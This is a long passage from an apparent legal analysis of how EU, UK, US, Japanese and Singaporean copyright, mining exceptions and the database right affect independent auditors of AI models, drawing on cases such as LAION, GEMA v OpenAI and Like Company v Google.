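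Relying on that finding to copy a website in 2026 would be risky, because language models can now read terms of use without much trouble, and the same sentence on the same page might today be an effective reservation. Mondaq's *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code* explains that a reservation can be treated as communication or as code, and finds support for both views in the text of Article 4. A clear objection from the website's owner may be enough under the first view, while the second requires an objection that an auditor's crawler can act on automatically. A careful auditor who relies on Article 4 should check the site's terms as well as its robots.txt file, which lists what automated visitors may collect.

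The Federal Court of Justice scheduled its hearing in the case (I ZR 281/25) for 3 September 2026. The news site Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the decision date. Either exception is enough for LAION to win, so the judges could uphold the result on research grounds without deciding what "machine-readable" means. Such a ruling would help universities but do little for journalists and commercial firms.

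### The missing definition of scientific research

The Hamburg courts had to work out what research is because EU legislation has never defined it. In *Mission without definition no more*, on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, Stephen Wyber, who works for library organisations, lists what EU laws suggest about its meaning. The 1996 Database Directive and the Copyright Directive both include the human and natural sciences. A 2001 copyright directive refers to "non-commercial" scientific research, which implies that research can also be commercial. The preamble to the 2022 Data Governance Act includes research under any organisational or financial structure, but excludes companies' work to develop or improve their own products.

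Some audits fit these clues better than others. A study that tests a new way of detecting memorised text is research on almost any view. A routine check, in which an evaluator runs a standard test on a newly released model and records whether it passes, is less clearly research. It is methodical and verifiable, two of the features that mattered in Hamburg, but it may add little to general knowledge beyond a fact about one product.

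In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a definition of scientific research to the GDPR to fill this gap. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data laws. Research could either contribute to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in novel ways. It would have to aim to increase society's general knowledge and wellbeing and follow the ethical standards of its field, but it could also serve a commercial interest. The routine check would be more likely to qualify under this wording, since it applies existing knowledge to a new model.

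The argument is mostly about how broadly to define scientific research. The GDPR relaxes some of its rules for such research, so a definition that includes commercial innovation could let companies use the relaxed rules for product development. A narrow definition would prevent this, but it might also exclude unconventional researchers, including some auditors. Wyber reports that, as of September 2026, members of the European Parliament from across the political spectrum had proposed a wide range of amendments and the wording was still unsettled.

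Wyber expects that a definition of scientific research would also guide courts and later legislation outside data protection. Its effect on Article 3 would be limited. Even if a generous definition established that a commercial firm does scientific research, the firm would still have to qualify as a research organisation. Non-profit evaluators have the most to gain, because they may qualify as research organisations and still face doubts about whether an audit is science.

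### Lawful access

Even a university must have lawful access to what it mines. Szkalej objects to this condition because it lets publishers block mining in practice, although the exception is mandatory in law. A publisher cannot forbid mining under a subscription, but it can decline to sell the subscription, or charge a research group far more than an ordinary reader. It can also limit download speeds for security reasons, so much that a study of a million articles would take years.

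Auditors have particular reason to worry about being refused a subscription, since neither publishers nor platform owners are obliged to give them one. A publisher that has licensed its archive to an AI developer may not want outsiders to investigate what the model does with it, and a developer may own the platform whose posts the auditor needs.

However, auditors already have lawful access to much of the material they want because it is on the open web. The Hamburg appeal court treated the preview image as lawfully accessible, although the picture agency had banned bots. Under the directive's preamble, lawful access also includes open-access publications and, for people attached to a university, the subscriptions they can use through it.

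Publishers can also defend the lawful access condition. Without it, any institution doing research could use the right to mine to get subscription content for free. The EU's legislators decided that rightholders should receive no compensation for mining under Article 3 because the harm to them would be minimal. The harm is plausibly minimal only if researchers have paid for access where others pay.

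So the objection matters little for a public forum but a lot for a scientific publisher's archive or a closed social network. Szkalej thinks EU countries could already do more to make the exception dependable, for example by giving researchers a quick way to challenge excessive download limits. But they cannot turn Article 3 into a right of access, and a publisher that refuses to deal with an auditor does not violate that article.

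### Like Company v Google

The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on mining for AI. Its first case on generative AI, Like Company v Google, comes from Hungary, where the operator of several web portals sued over Google's Gemini chatbot. One of the portals had reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that when a user asked for a summary of the article, Gemini described a pool measuring 25 by 15 metres, which the article did not mention.

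Like Company relies on press publishers' separate right over online use of their publications. It claims that Google trained Gemini on its articles and reproduced them in answers. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser who proposes a solution to the judges, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. The judges often follow an advocate general's proposal, but it doesn't bind them, and they have only begun to deliberate.

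According to *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, Szpunar advises the judges not to answer the questions about training. Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and in his view training isn't an "online use" of a press publication anyway. Any auditor would recognize this lack of evidence. A small publisher cannot inspect Gemini's training data, and a summary containing an invented swimming pool is poor proof of what the model was trained on.

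Szpunar nevertheless discussed training, in case the Court wanted guidance. He concluded that developers may as a rule train language models on protected works under the general mining exception. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the two limits he set. Developers must have lawful access, so they may not collect works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries or bypass technical protection. They must also respect reservations of rights. Szpunar accepts robots.txt, and even terms of use, as reservations if current crawlers can reliably interpret them.

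If the Court agrees, auditors who use Article 4 can hardly complain that mining for AI misuses the exception. They would also have little reason to fear that a court will read "mining" narrowly in their own case, because an audit is closer to the traditional idea of analysis than training is. According to Mondaq, the Budapest Court of Appeal had already taken a broad view, treating large-scale scraping and indexing as mining under Article 4. On reservations, though, Szpunar's opinion points to a different result from the Hamburg appeal court's. An auditor crawling the web in 2026 would have to respect many statements reserving rights that one crawling in 2021 could ignore.

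Szpunar's view of lawful access also makes it harder for an auditor to show that a developer trained on a pirate library of books. The most direct method is to compare the model's answers with the library's own files, including their scanning errors and missing pages. But an auditor who downloads those files is collecting from the kind of source Szpunar would rule out. She might reply that the directive requires lawful access to the work, and that her university already subscribes to the same books. That argument is reasonable, but a collection of several million pirated books would be a poor first test case for it. Using lawfully obtained editions is safer, although a match would not show where the developer got the book.

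### Does a model contain copies?

If a trained model contains copies of protected works, anyone who stores the model may also be copying those works, including an auditor who downloads its weights.

The Munich Regional Court took this view in November 2025. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple requests. The court held that the lyrics were fixed in the models' parameters. It considered this a reproduction, even though nobody could point to a stored text file, because the lyrics could be made perceptible with technical means.

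OpenAI invoked the mining exception. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), a commentary from a European digital policy organisation, stresses that the court accepted this defence in part. The exception can cover copies a developer makes to assemble and analyse its training data. It doesn't cover memorisation, because a song that stays in the finished model no longer serves analysis and can compete with the original.

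Critics think the judges misunderstood the technology. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the court found infringement merely because a work could be reconstructed, without any physical copy inside the model. He argues that this stretches the concept of reproduction and defeats the purpose of the mining exceptions. The court's supporters can answer that copyright has never depended on the file format. A compressed recording contains no recognisable sound wave either, but playing it produces the song. This comparison is strong for lyrics that the model outputs almost every time, but weak for a passage that appears once in many thousands of attempts.

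In the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Szpunar concludes that using protected works for training involves acts of reproduction. He treats "the trained model in itself" as a separate topic from the copying before and during training, and the Court's press release includes no conclusion about the model. He also warns that some of his views are provisional on matters the case doesn't require him to decide. His broad approval of training therefore doesn't amount to approval of every model that results. One can accept that Article 4 covers the training, as the Munich court partly did, and still hold that the finished model infringes.

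A middle position comes from American law. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* predicts that courts in the United States will take a functional approach and find a copy of a work in a model only if the work is easy to extract. The paper describes this outcome as the most likely one, but unsatisfying as policy. Under this test, the Llama 3.1 70B model might contain a copy of the first *Harry Potter* novel, much of which it can reproduce word for word when prompted, but not of an obscure memoir that appeared only once in its training data.

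### Hosting open weights

These views lead to different advice for a laboratory that wants to download an open-weight model to its own server, let outsiders query it there, and post a modified version for others to download. Researchers need to do all three. For example, the open replication of Anthropic's auditing game depended on releasing an altered version of a Llama model.

If a model contains no copies, copyright in the training material does not prevent any of these, although a user who draws out a protected text may still cause an infringement. If the Munich court is right, downloading a model copies every song and book it has memorised. A university could argue that Article 3 permits this because it copies the model, including any texts inside, for automated analysis. A developer's official release is also a much more respectable source than a pirate site. The argument seems partly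 sound, but access to an infringing copy may not be lawful.

Article 3 doesn't permit public hosting, because it doesn't cover making works available to the public. A later judgment by the same Munich chamber increases the risk of hosting a model publicly. Conventus Law reports that in a case against the music generator Suno, over six compositions, the court prohibited both the memorisation in the model and the offering of the model to the public. Posting weights for public download hands over the whole model, which looks at least as much like distribution as letting customers use it. However, an academic who posts weights is a less attractive target for a lawsuit than a commercial service like Suno.

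A laboratory would not usually know which works are easy to extract from a model until it has tested for them. Under the functional approach, an audit showing that the model recites a novel is also good evidence that the laboratory's own server holds a copy of that novel. A prudent university might then take the model offline, and other researchers could no longer check the result.

Rightholders have so far had better reasons to sue OpenAI than to sue a doctoral student, and a songwriter would have little reason to spend money suing a laboratory that exposes copying. Hosting platforms are more cautious than individual researchers, however, and a platform could remove a model after a complaint without waiting for a judgment. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, written by a group of copyright scholars for the Like Company case, warns that a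 rash decision could push Europe towards AI systems that non-European multinationals offer only as a service. Auditors would then again have to rely on querying chatbots whose internals they cannot see.

### The forum team's copies

The non-profit team investigating the health chatbot is in a fairly strong position if research is its main purpose. If it works in the EU, Article 3 lets it copy the openly readable posts, including the later ones it needs as controls, and make the cleaned and reformatted versions its software requires. The exception applies without the patients' permission, even if the website has reserved its rights. Article 7 makes the forum's ban on scraping unenforceable where it conflicts with the exception, though a forum that chooses American law in its terms may dispute that. The team can keep its copies, stored securely, for as long as it needs them for research or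 to verify the result.

Sending the openings of posts to the chatbot is less clearly lawful, because it puts copies on the developer's computers. The team can argue that prompting is part of its automated analysis, and it should keep the extracts short. Registering with an invented diagnosis would not give the team lawful access to the members-only pages.

If the team is mainly a campaign group or a business, it must rely on Article 4, and the forum's terms become the main difficulty. A ban on all automated access doesn't mention mining, which helped LAION in 2021 but is unlikely to be a safe defence now. The team could also argue that Article 4 refers to reservations by rightholders, whereas the patients own the copyright in their posts and the operator has only a licence. But the operator of a European forum may hold its own database right, which it can certainly reserve. Such a team should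 do the audit with a university, and agree in writing before the first download that the university directs the research and holds the copies.

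## What does the database right add to copyright?

Copyright in a patient forum covers the wording of the posts but not the facts in them, such as the dose a patient took or the side effect she noticed, so copyright doesn't stop an auditor from copying those facts into a spreadsheet. In the EU, the database right might stop the auditor, because it protects the maker's investment in the database and so covers even bare facts and numbers. The right comes from the 1996 Database Directive (*Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases*).

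A database, for this purpose, is a collection of independent items, arranged systematically or methodically, that a user can retrieve one by one. A searchable forum seems to fit. The right requires a substantial investment of money or effort in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents, and the "maker" is whoever took the initiative and bore the financial risk. A Dutch court held in December 2021 that the national company register had no database right, because the government funds the register and would cover any loss. In Italy, however, public bodies can hold the right.

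Only EU nationals, residents and companies qualify for the database right. Boiko (2026) points out in *Legality and Challenges of Web Scraping Databases in the European Union* that international treaties don't recognise the right. An American company such as PatientsLikeMe therefore can't normally claim it.

The maker of a database can prevent others from extracting or re-utilising all or a substantial part of its contents. Extraction means transferring the contents to another medium, even temporarily, but does not include merely consulting the database. Re-utilisation means making the contents available to the public. A part can be substantial because of its size or the investment it represents. Taking small parts repeatedly and systematically is also unlawful if it conflicts with the database's normal exploitation or unreasonably harms the maker, so an audit team can't avoid the right by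 downloading 1% of a forum every night.

The right lasts fifteen years from the January after the maker completes the database or first makes it public. A substantial new investment gives the resulting database a new term, so a forum that keeps adding and checking posts might renew its right indefinitely. The Court of Justice has not decided whether a new term also covers old entries that nobody has rechecked.

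### From race cards to job advertisements

The Court of Justice narrowed the right in 2004, in *The British Horseracing Board Ltd and Others v William Hill Organization Ltd*. The Board administered British racing and kept a large database of horses and races. William Hill, a bookmaker, displayed the runners on its betting website. The Court held that investment in "obtaining" data means the cost of finding and collecting existing material, not the cost of creating data. SCL's *Court of Appeal Cuts Back the Legal Protection for Databases* explains that this defeated the Board's claim because the money spent choosing which horses would run went into creating the lists. The Court also found that William Hill had not taken a substantial part of the database.

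Derclaye and Husovec observe in *Sui Generis Database Protection 2.0* that the database right doesn't cover an airline's timetable, because the airline spent its money creating the data rather than obtaining it. A company that bought the same timetable might have a right in its copy. An auditor therefore can't tell from the database alone whether the right covers it, and would need to know how the company spent its money.

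Other parts of the 2004 judgment are less helpful to auditors. Publishing a database doesn't end the maker's right, and copying from an indirect source can infringe it. A team that takes the forum's posts from a public web archive may still be extracting from the forum's database.

*Innoweb* (2013) concerned a Dutch search engine for car advertisements, which passed each user's query to other websites in real time and displayed the combined results. The Court treated this as re-utilisation of the whole or a substantial part of a database, even if each search returned only a few advertisements. Users no longer needed to visit the original sites, which could lose the income meant to repay their investment. An audit team that published a searchable copy of the forum so that readers could check its findings would offer much the same service.

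The Court added a condition in *CV-Online Latvia v Melons* (2021). Melons ran a search engine that copied and indexed job advertisements from several websites, including CV-Online's, and linked back to the originals. The Court held that this was both extraction and re-utilisation, but that CV-Online could prohibit it only if it endangered the company's chance of recovering its investment through the normal operation of the database. National courts must balance the maker's interest against that of users and competitors in accessing the information and building new products with it.

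Derclaye and Husovec consider this a significant shift. On their reading, a use that poses little risk to the investment is usually lawful, while a high-risk use infringes even if the public gains a lot from it. A Swedish court soon applied the test against a parking app that had placed itself between another parking service and that service's customers.

### The Ryanair paradox

In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), a Dutch price comparison site had taken flight data from Ryanair's website, whose terms prohibited automated extraction for commercial purposes. PR Aviation sought to rely on the Database Directive, which lets lawful users of a public database extract and reuse insubstantial parts for any purpose and voids contract terms that say otherwise.

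The case reached the Court of Justice on the assumption that neither copyright nor the database right covered Ryanair's data. The Court decided that the minimum freedom applies only to databases protected by one of those rights. IPPT's *Database Rights*, a digest of European judgments, records that the directive therefore didn't stop Ryanair from limiting use by contract. A company with no right in its data can restrict the data more freely by contract than a company that has such a right.

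An auditor might want a small sample of an airline's fares to check what a travel chatbot tells customers. If the airline had a database right, she could take the sample whatever its terms said. Because the airline has no such right, its terms can forbid this if she has accepted them. The Copyright Directive's ban on contract terms that block research mining may not help either, because an exception only limits a right, and here there is no right to limit. Derclaye and Husovec think the Court got this wrong. They want legislators to treat the Database Directive as a complete statement of how the law protects databases, so that companies could not recreate that protection by contract.

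### Copying the whole forum

Suppose a European company runs the patient forum. Members write the posts without pay, so the company has to point to other spending. It could say that it collects existing posts, employs moderators to verify them and pays for the software that presents them. The audit team could reply that members create the posts on the forum, so the company doesn't collect existing ones, and that moderators check for civility more than medical accuracy. *CV-Online* also involved material written by others, in that case employers' advertisements, but it doesn't settle the argument because the Court assumed that the database qualified and left the Latvian judges to check. A large commercial forum with paid staff would probably qualify, and a small one run by volunteers probably wouldn't.

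Copying every post is clearly extraction, but it is harder to say whether it endangers the company's investment. A private copy on a research server doesn't draw members or advertisers away, and Derclaye and Husovec believe that mining generally does not harm the database maker. They even suggest that *CV-Online* may have made the mining exceptions redundant for the database right.

The forum's best argument is that it sells access to researchers, so it loses a fee on every free copy. This argument is serious where the company normally sells data. But if a refused licence always counted as harm, every unlicensed copy would be harmful and the Court's test would make no difference. The Court of Justice has not applied the test to an audit. The team can improve its position by copying only what it needs for the comparison and keeping the copy private.

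Publication carries more risk. Derclaye and Husovec expect that journalists may study a database but will still be able to show the public very little of it. A handful of quoted posts would normally be an insubstantial part. Posting the full collection online so that others can repeat the audit would be re-utilisation, and the copy could serve as a free substitute for the forum.

Research organisations can avoid most of this argument because Article 3 of the Copyright Directive covers extraction from protected databases. *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training* (Rosati, 2025) notes that Article 4 covers it too. *CV-Online* therefore helps the freelance journalist most. Even if the forum has opted out of Article 4, she can argue that her copying doesn't threaten the forum's investment. This answers only the database claim. The patients keep their copyright, so she has a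 complete answer only if she copies material without copyright, such as a table of doses.

The British mining exception doesn't cover the database right, which the United Kingdom kept when it left the EU. According to White (2025), in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, researchers there have to rely on an older database exception, which allows lawful users to extract material for non-commercial research if they name the source. Rosati writes that the British government proposed an exception in 2022 for mining of any kind, including mining of databases, and abandoned it in 2023. A commercial auditor in London can use neither the mining exception nor the older one. She can ask a British court to follow *CV-Online*, but that judgment came after Brexit and doesn't bind British courts.

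### Corpora, outputs and weights

A developer may want to use the same right against auditors. Its collection of training data, or corpus, is the best candidate for protection, because finding, filtering and labelling existing documents is close to the kind of investment that the British Horseracing Board lacked. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide by lawyers at Sidley Austin, accepts that training datasets may qualify.

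An auditor could object that developers often cut and shuffle texts into one long stream, from which nobody can retrieve a single document. That objection fails if the developer also keeps the documents in indexed files. She could also argue that a secret corpus does nothing for the information market the directive was meant to encourage. But the directive's wording suggests that it protects unpublished databases too, because the fifteen-year term starts when the maker completes the database and a separate rule covers databases that later become public. The Court of Justice has not ruled on whether the right covers a training corpus. Most leading developers are American and would fall outside the right, but France's Mistral could try to claim it.

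The claim would matter mainly once an auditor had access to the corpus and wanted to take a copy away. The Database Directive's minimum freedom to use small parts applies only to databases available to the public, and so do its older exceptions for research and for court or administrative proceedings. Article 3 of the Copyright Directive requires only lawful access, so a university that had been given access could still rely on it.

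Collections of model outputs are less likely to qualify for the database right. A developer that has its model write a million practice conversations is creating data, and the 2004 judgment excludes the cost of doing so. The developer would have to show substantial separate spending on checking or arranging the results. Gathering chatbot answers that other people have posted online is collecting existing material, so a European auditor who spent enough on it might hold a database right of her own.

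Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* (2024) sets out the case for protecting weights. The directive's preamble mentions collections of numbers, and software can easily find any given number in a file of weights. In a 2015 case about Bavarian topographic maps, the Court defined databases broadly and held that an item has independent value if interested third parties find it informative. The article also suggests that weights represent information that already existed in the training data, so investment in training would count as investment in obtaining that information, or in arranging and presenting it.

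White makes the stronger case, which is that a trained model is not a protected database. A hiker can still use a point copied from a map to find a hut, but a single weight, say 0.0137, has no meaning outside its model. Training also produces the weights, so its cost looks like the cost of creating data, and testing a model while building it is part of the same process. Dreyfus' *How to protect an AI trained model* (2026), from a French law firm, likewise concludes that a trained model is not a protected database. However, White cites researchers at the Max Planck Institute who think complex models may need a different assessment from simple ones, and the Court of Justice has not decided the point.

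A developer would also take a risk by making the claim. If it tells one court that its weights store information from the training data, a songwriter can quote that statement in another court as evidence that the model contains her lyrics.

If model weights did qualify for the database right, a European developer could use it to control copies of an open model and perhaps modified versions. Retraining might renew the period of protection. A laboratory that released altered models for auditing research would depend even more on the developer's licence.

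### Did the right produce more databases?

The EU created the right to encourage companies to build databases, and the European Commission has twice evaluated whether it worked. In 2005 the Commission surveyed European database companies and counted entries in the Gale Directory of Databases, an international catalogue. The directory listed 3,092 databases from the EU in 1998, 4,085 in 2001 and 3,095 in 2004. Europe produced about one database for every two American ones in 1996, and about one for every three in 2004, although the United States had no equivalent right.

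For its 2018 evaluation, the Commission used a public consultation and an outside study that combined interviews, a survey, and legal and economic analysis. Derclaye, who co-wrote the study, and Husovec report that both evaluations found no evidence that the right had any economic impact. The Commission kept the right after each evaluation.

These methods could not have detected a modest effect. Counting catalogue entries gives a small database the same weight as a huge one, the technology crash of the early 2000s fell in the middle of the period, and companies that benefit from a right have reason to praise it in a survey. Still, neither evaluation supports a maker's claim that audits would discourage investment. Bernier, Busse and Bubela (2023) note in *Public Biological Databases and the Sui Generis Database Right* that European courts have read the right narrowly, which in their view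 lets scientists reuse biological databases.

### Machine data and ownership

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, removes the database right from data obtained or generated by connected products, such as cars, fridges and blood glucose monitors, and by their related services. Manufacturers can't use the right to block the access that the Act gives users. An auditor who studies a car's driving software with data from its owner therefore doesn't risk a database right claim over that data. The exclusion covers a voice assistant only so far as the assistant interacts with a connected product, and it doesn't cover an ordinary chatbot in a web browser.

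Derclaye and Husovec criticised the draft for excluding machine-generated data from the database right without stopping national laws from protecting it in other ways. They would have preferred a presumption that such data lacks the investment the right requires, together with a ban on equivalent national protection.

In *Building a European Data Economy* (2017), the Commission had earlier considered the opposite approach, a "data producer's right" that would let the owner or long-term user of a machine decide who used the non-personal data it generated. The proposal mentioned exceptions for manufacturers and for public authorities, for example to manage traffic, but none for independent auditors. Critics replied that businesses already had good reasons to collect such data, and that another exclusive right would make it harder to use. The Commission dropped the idea and turned to access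 rules.

China has gone further towards treating data as property. In December 2022 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a policy that divides control of data into rights to hold it, to process and use it, and to market products made from it. For instance, a hospital could hold patient records while a developer used them and a third company sold the resulting dataset. The policy calls for government supervision and encourages a market in compliance certification and security audits. It doesn't give outsiders a right to inspect data, so a university or journalist could not use it to gain access that a company had refused.

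## Do countries with looser copying rules get more research?

A freelance journalist who copies a European forum for an audit has to respect opt-outs and may face a database right claim. The United States has no database right and no statutory opt-out, and anyone can invoke fair use, its main copyright defence. Japan and Singapore also let commercial auditors copy, while the United Kingdom limits its mining exception to non-commercial research. If copying rules have much effect on research, countries with looser rules should produce more research that depends on copying. Several scholars have tried to test this.

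### Fair use in the United States

American researchers who mine protected works mostly rely on fair use, a defence that lets people use a work without permission if the use is fair. Courts decide case by case and weigh four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it puts the work to a new purpose;
2. the nature of the work, since a novel gets stronger protection than a list of instructions;
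3. how much of the work the user took;
4. the effect on the market for the work or on its value.

The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports more than 70 AI copyright cases in American courts, most of them involving fair use. The most useful precedents for auditors are older. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), a federal appeals court allowed a group of libraries to scan whole books for a search engine that listed the pages containing a word without showing the text. The following year, the same court approved Google's book search, which displayed short snippets. An audit that compares a chatbot's answers with copied posts is similar because it uses the posts to produce information about them.

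Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a model on books was highly transformative and therefore fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, because the authors had presented too little evidence that their sales were harmed. He warned that unlicensed training would often be illegal, since a model can flood the market with competing books.

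The AI company ROSS Intelligence used case summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search tool. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, an appeals court, ruled that this was not fair use. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so the law on chatbots remains open (The Rio Times, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026).

An auditor should fare better than any of these defendants. The audit has a new purpose, and nobody will read an auditor's private copy of a forum instead of visiting the forum. Forum posts are mostly factual, which helps a little. The auditor copies them whole, but the HathiTrust court accepted the copying of entire books because full-text search requires the full text. A commercial audit firm would have a weaker case than a university on the first fair use factor, though a transformative purpose can outweigh a commercial one.

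As with the European database right, the publisher's best reply is that it has lost a licence fee. American courts disagree about this argument. The trial judge in the ROSS case counted harm to a possible market for AI training data. The HathiTrust court held that a lost fee matters only if the use substitutes for the original, and both California judges refused to count lost fees for training licences. Most audits would pass under the HathiTrust approach. An evaluator that copied a publisher's exam questions and sold them as a test for AI models might not, because it would be competing with the publisher for customers.

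Fair use may also help an auditor who wants to compare a model's answers with files from a pirate library. Alsup's ruling counts against her if she keeps the files as a general collection. Chhabria, however, took into account that Meta downloaded its files for training, and an auditor could ask a court to consider the purpose of her downloads too. In the EU, she would have almost no argument under Advocate General Szpunar's reading of lawful access.

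The main drawback of fair use is that a researcher learns whether her copying was fair only after someone has sued. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, even if the owner proves no loss. A team that copies posts from a patient forum faces less risk, because owners can claim these damages only for works they registered in time, and patients don't register their posts. Courts must also waive the damages for employees of non-profit universities, libraries and archives who had reasonable grounds to think their copying was fair. A journalist who copies registered news articles has neither protection.

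### The British research exception

Section 29A of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, introduced in 2014, allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis if the only purpose is non-commercial research. The researcher must acknowledge the source where practicable. A contract term that forbids such copying is unenforceable. Researchers without an institution can use this exception, but not the one in Article 3 of the EU's Copyright Directive.

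A commercial audit firm cannot use the section, and a journalist who sells her story probably can't either. It is less clear whether a non-profit evaluator paid by a developer can, and Rosati found no court decision applying the section as of 2025. She also notes that it doesn't cover transferring the copies. A British team could therefore copy the patient forum and run its comparison, but would need permission before giving its copy to an outside reviewer, which is a serious gap if the audit is disputed.

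British law is more favourable to auditors who host open-weight models. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court held that a model trained abroad can be an infringing copy only if it contains or reproduces a protected work, and it found no evidence that the image generator Stable Diffusion did. The case was under appeal in March 2026. Even if the ruling stands, a firm is liable for importing or commercially dealing in an infringing copy only if it knows, or has reason to believe, that the copy infringes. A firm that finds long passages of novels in a model may therefore lose the defence that it had no reason to believe this.

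The UK Government had planned to add a broader exception with an opt-out, similar to Article 4 of the EU directive. Its consultation received 11,520 responses. Of the respondents who stated a preference, 81% wanted licences to be compulsory in all cases, and only 3% supported the government's plan. Many responses repeated templates from campaigning organisations, so these shares are a poor guide to public opinion, but they influenced the government, which dropped the opt-out exception as its preferred option in its March 2026 report and promised to gather more evidence. The government also said it did not see the existing research exception, section 29A, as a significant obstacle to licensing, so that exception looks likely to remain.

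The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) describes two narrower ideas from the consultation. One would extend the research exception to commercial science, which would help audit firms directly. The other would let AI tools use protected content to detect harm. That might cover software that searches a training set for abuse images, but perhaps not a study of whether a chatbot recites novels. Both exceptions would apply only to lawfully acquired material, so neither would let an auditor see a developer's training data.

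### Japan and Singapore

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act permits people to use a work when they don't intend to enjoy, or let others enjoy, the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it. Reading a novel for pleasure is enjoyment in this sense, but counting its words with a program is not. The article lists data analysis as an example and defines it to include comparison, which fits an audit well. The article allows commercial use and does not expressly require lawful access, but the use must not unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests.

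Guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs narrows the exception considerably. According to the UK Government, the exception doesn't cover datasets that a company sells for analysis, or material that its owner has restricted by technical means, including robots.txt. An auditor in Japan therefore can't copy a dataset that a publisher sells for text mining without paying, and a forum may be able to block her with a robots.txt file. The guidance also excludes generating material similar to protected works. This might rule out prompting a chatbot to recite a song, though an auditor could argue that she is interested only in measuring the recitation. A separate article, 47-5, allows minor quotation alongside the results of an analysis, so she could publish a few short matching passages.

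As written, Singapore's exception, section 244 of its Copyright Act 2021, suits auditors best. It permits copying for "computational data analysis", which includes extracting information from works and using them to improve a computer program, for commercial or non-commercial purposes. Users may give copies to others to verify the results or for joint research, and a contract can't exclude the exception. Users must have lawful access to the works. Someone who unknowingly copies from an infringing source is still protected, unless the source was an obviously illegal website.

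So an audit firm in Singapore could copy the open part of the patient forum, charge its client, and send the copy to a university to check the result. No other country in this comparison so clearly allows all three. A dispute would probably start over whether the firm had lawful access. Bypassing a paywall makes access unlawful, and breaking a website's terms can too, unless those terms are void because they try to exclude the exception. It isn't obvious how to tell a void ban on analysis from a valid condition on access.

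*Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception* (Singapore Academy of Law, January 2026) proposes reforms on these issues. It deals separately with access in breach of contract, machine-readable instructions on websites, and outsourcing the analysis to another company. It also discusses how the exception applies to each stage of AI development, including safety training and a stage it calls "evaluation and benchmarking". This is unusually close to auditing for a copyright proposal, but it covers evaluation as part of developing a model, and an outside auditor may have no part in that.

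| | United States | United Kingdom | Japan | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Fair use | Section 29A | Article 30-4 | Section 244 |
| Purpose | Any, if the four factors favour it | Computational analysis for non-commercial research | Data analysis and other uses without "enjoyment" of the work | Computational data analysis |
| Commercial auditors | Yes, but it may count against them | No | Yes | Yes |
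| Access | A pirated source may count against the user | Lawful access | No express condition | Lawful access |
| Contract bans on copying | Can be enforceable | Unenforceable | Unsettled | Void |
| Sharing copies | If the sharing is also fair | Only with permission | Within the same limits as copying | To verify results or for joint research |

A team spread over several countries can't simply choose the most permissive country's law. Copyright law is territorial, so the law of the place where someone makes a copy normally governs it. Large developers take advantage of this by training in the United States. A British university could likewise ask an American partner to do the copying, but a partner that started from the British team's copies would run into the ban on transferring them. *Legal reform to enhance global text and data mining research* (2022), by Fiil-Flynn and co-authors in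 the journal *Science*, argues that these differences between national laws limit where and how researchers can mine data. The Taper's *Friday Read* (2022), a post by one of the 18 scholars who signed the article, blames copyright treaties that protect owners clearly but researchers only vaguely.

### Counting data mining articles

The best-known attempt to measure the effect of these rules is by an economist, a lawyer and a political scientist. Handke, Guibault and Vallbé, in *Is Europe Falling Behind in Data Mining?* (2015), compared 42 countries from 1992 to 2014: the 15 largest EU members and the 27 largest other economies. They searched Web of Science, a database of academic journals, for articles with "data mining" as a topic, and found 18,441. To allow for the size of each country's research system, they calculated

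data mining share = 1,000 × (data mining articles / all research articles)

for every country and year. They then sorted countries by whether an academic with lawful access to a work could mine it without asking the owner. Most of the EU went into the "not allowed" group, because the Copyright Directive did not yet exist. The United States was "probably allowed", as were Canada and South Korea from 2012. Only Japan from 2010 and the UK from 2014 counted as "allowed".

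| Mining without the owner's consent | Average data mining share | Observations (one country in one year) |
|---|---|---|
| Not allowed | 0.54 | 528 |
| Probably not allowed | 0.67 | 162 |
| Probably allowed | 1.64 | 71 |
| Allowed | 0.60 | 6 |

Data mining's share of research was thus three times as large where it was probably lawful as where it was not. The difference remained after Handke and colleagues adjusted for income per head, population, the rule of law and total research output. After this adjustment, countries in the "probably allowed" group published about 1.5 more data mining articles per thousand than those in the "not allowed" group, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.01). The "allowed" group showed no significant effect, which the researchers attributed to the group's size and to how recently Japan and the UK had changed their laws.

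These differences are large, but the count covers data mining in general and does not measure AI audits. It includes articles about mining algorithms, and a search for "data mining" also finds studies of hospital records or shopping receipts, for which copyright hardly matters. Chatbots like today's did not exist in 2014, and many audits of them depend more on access to the model than on copying anyone's work.

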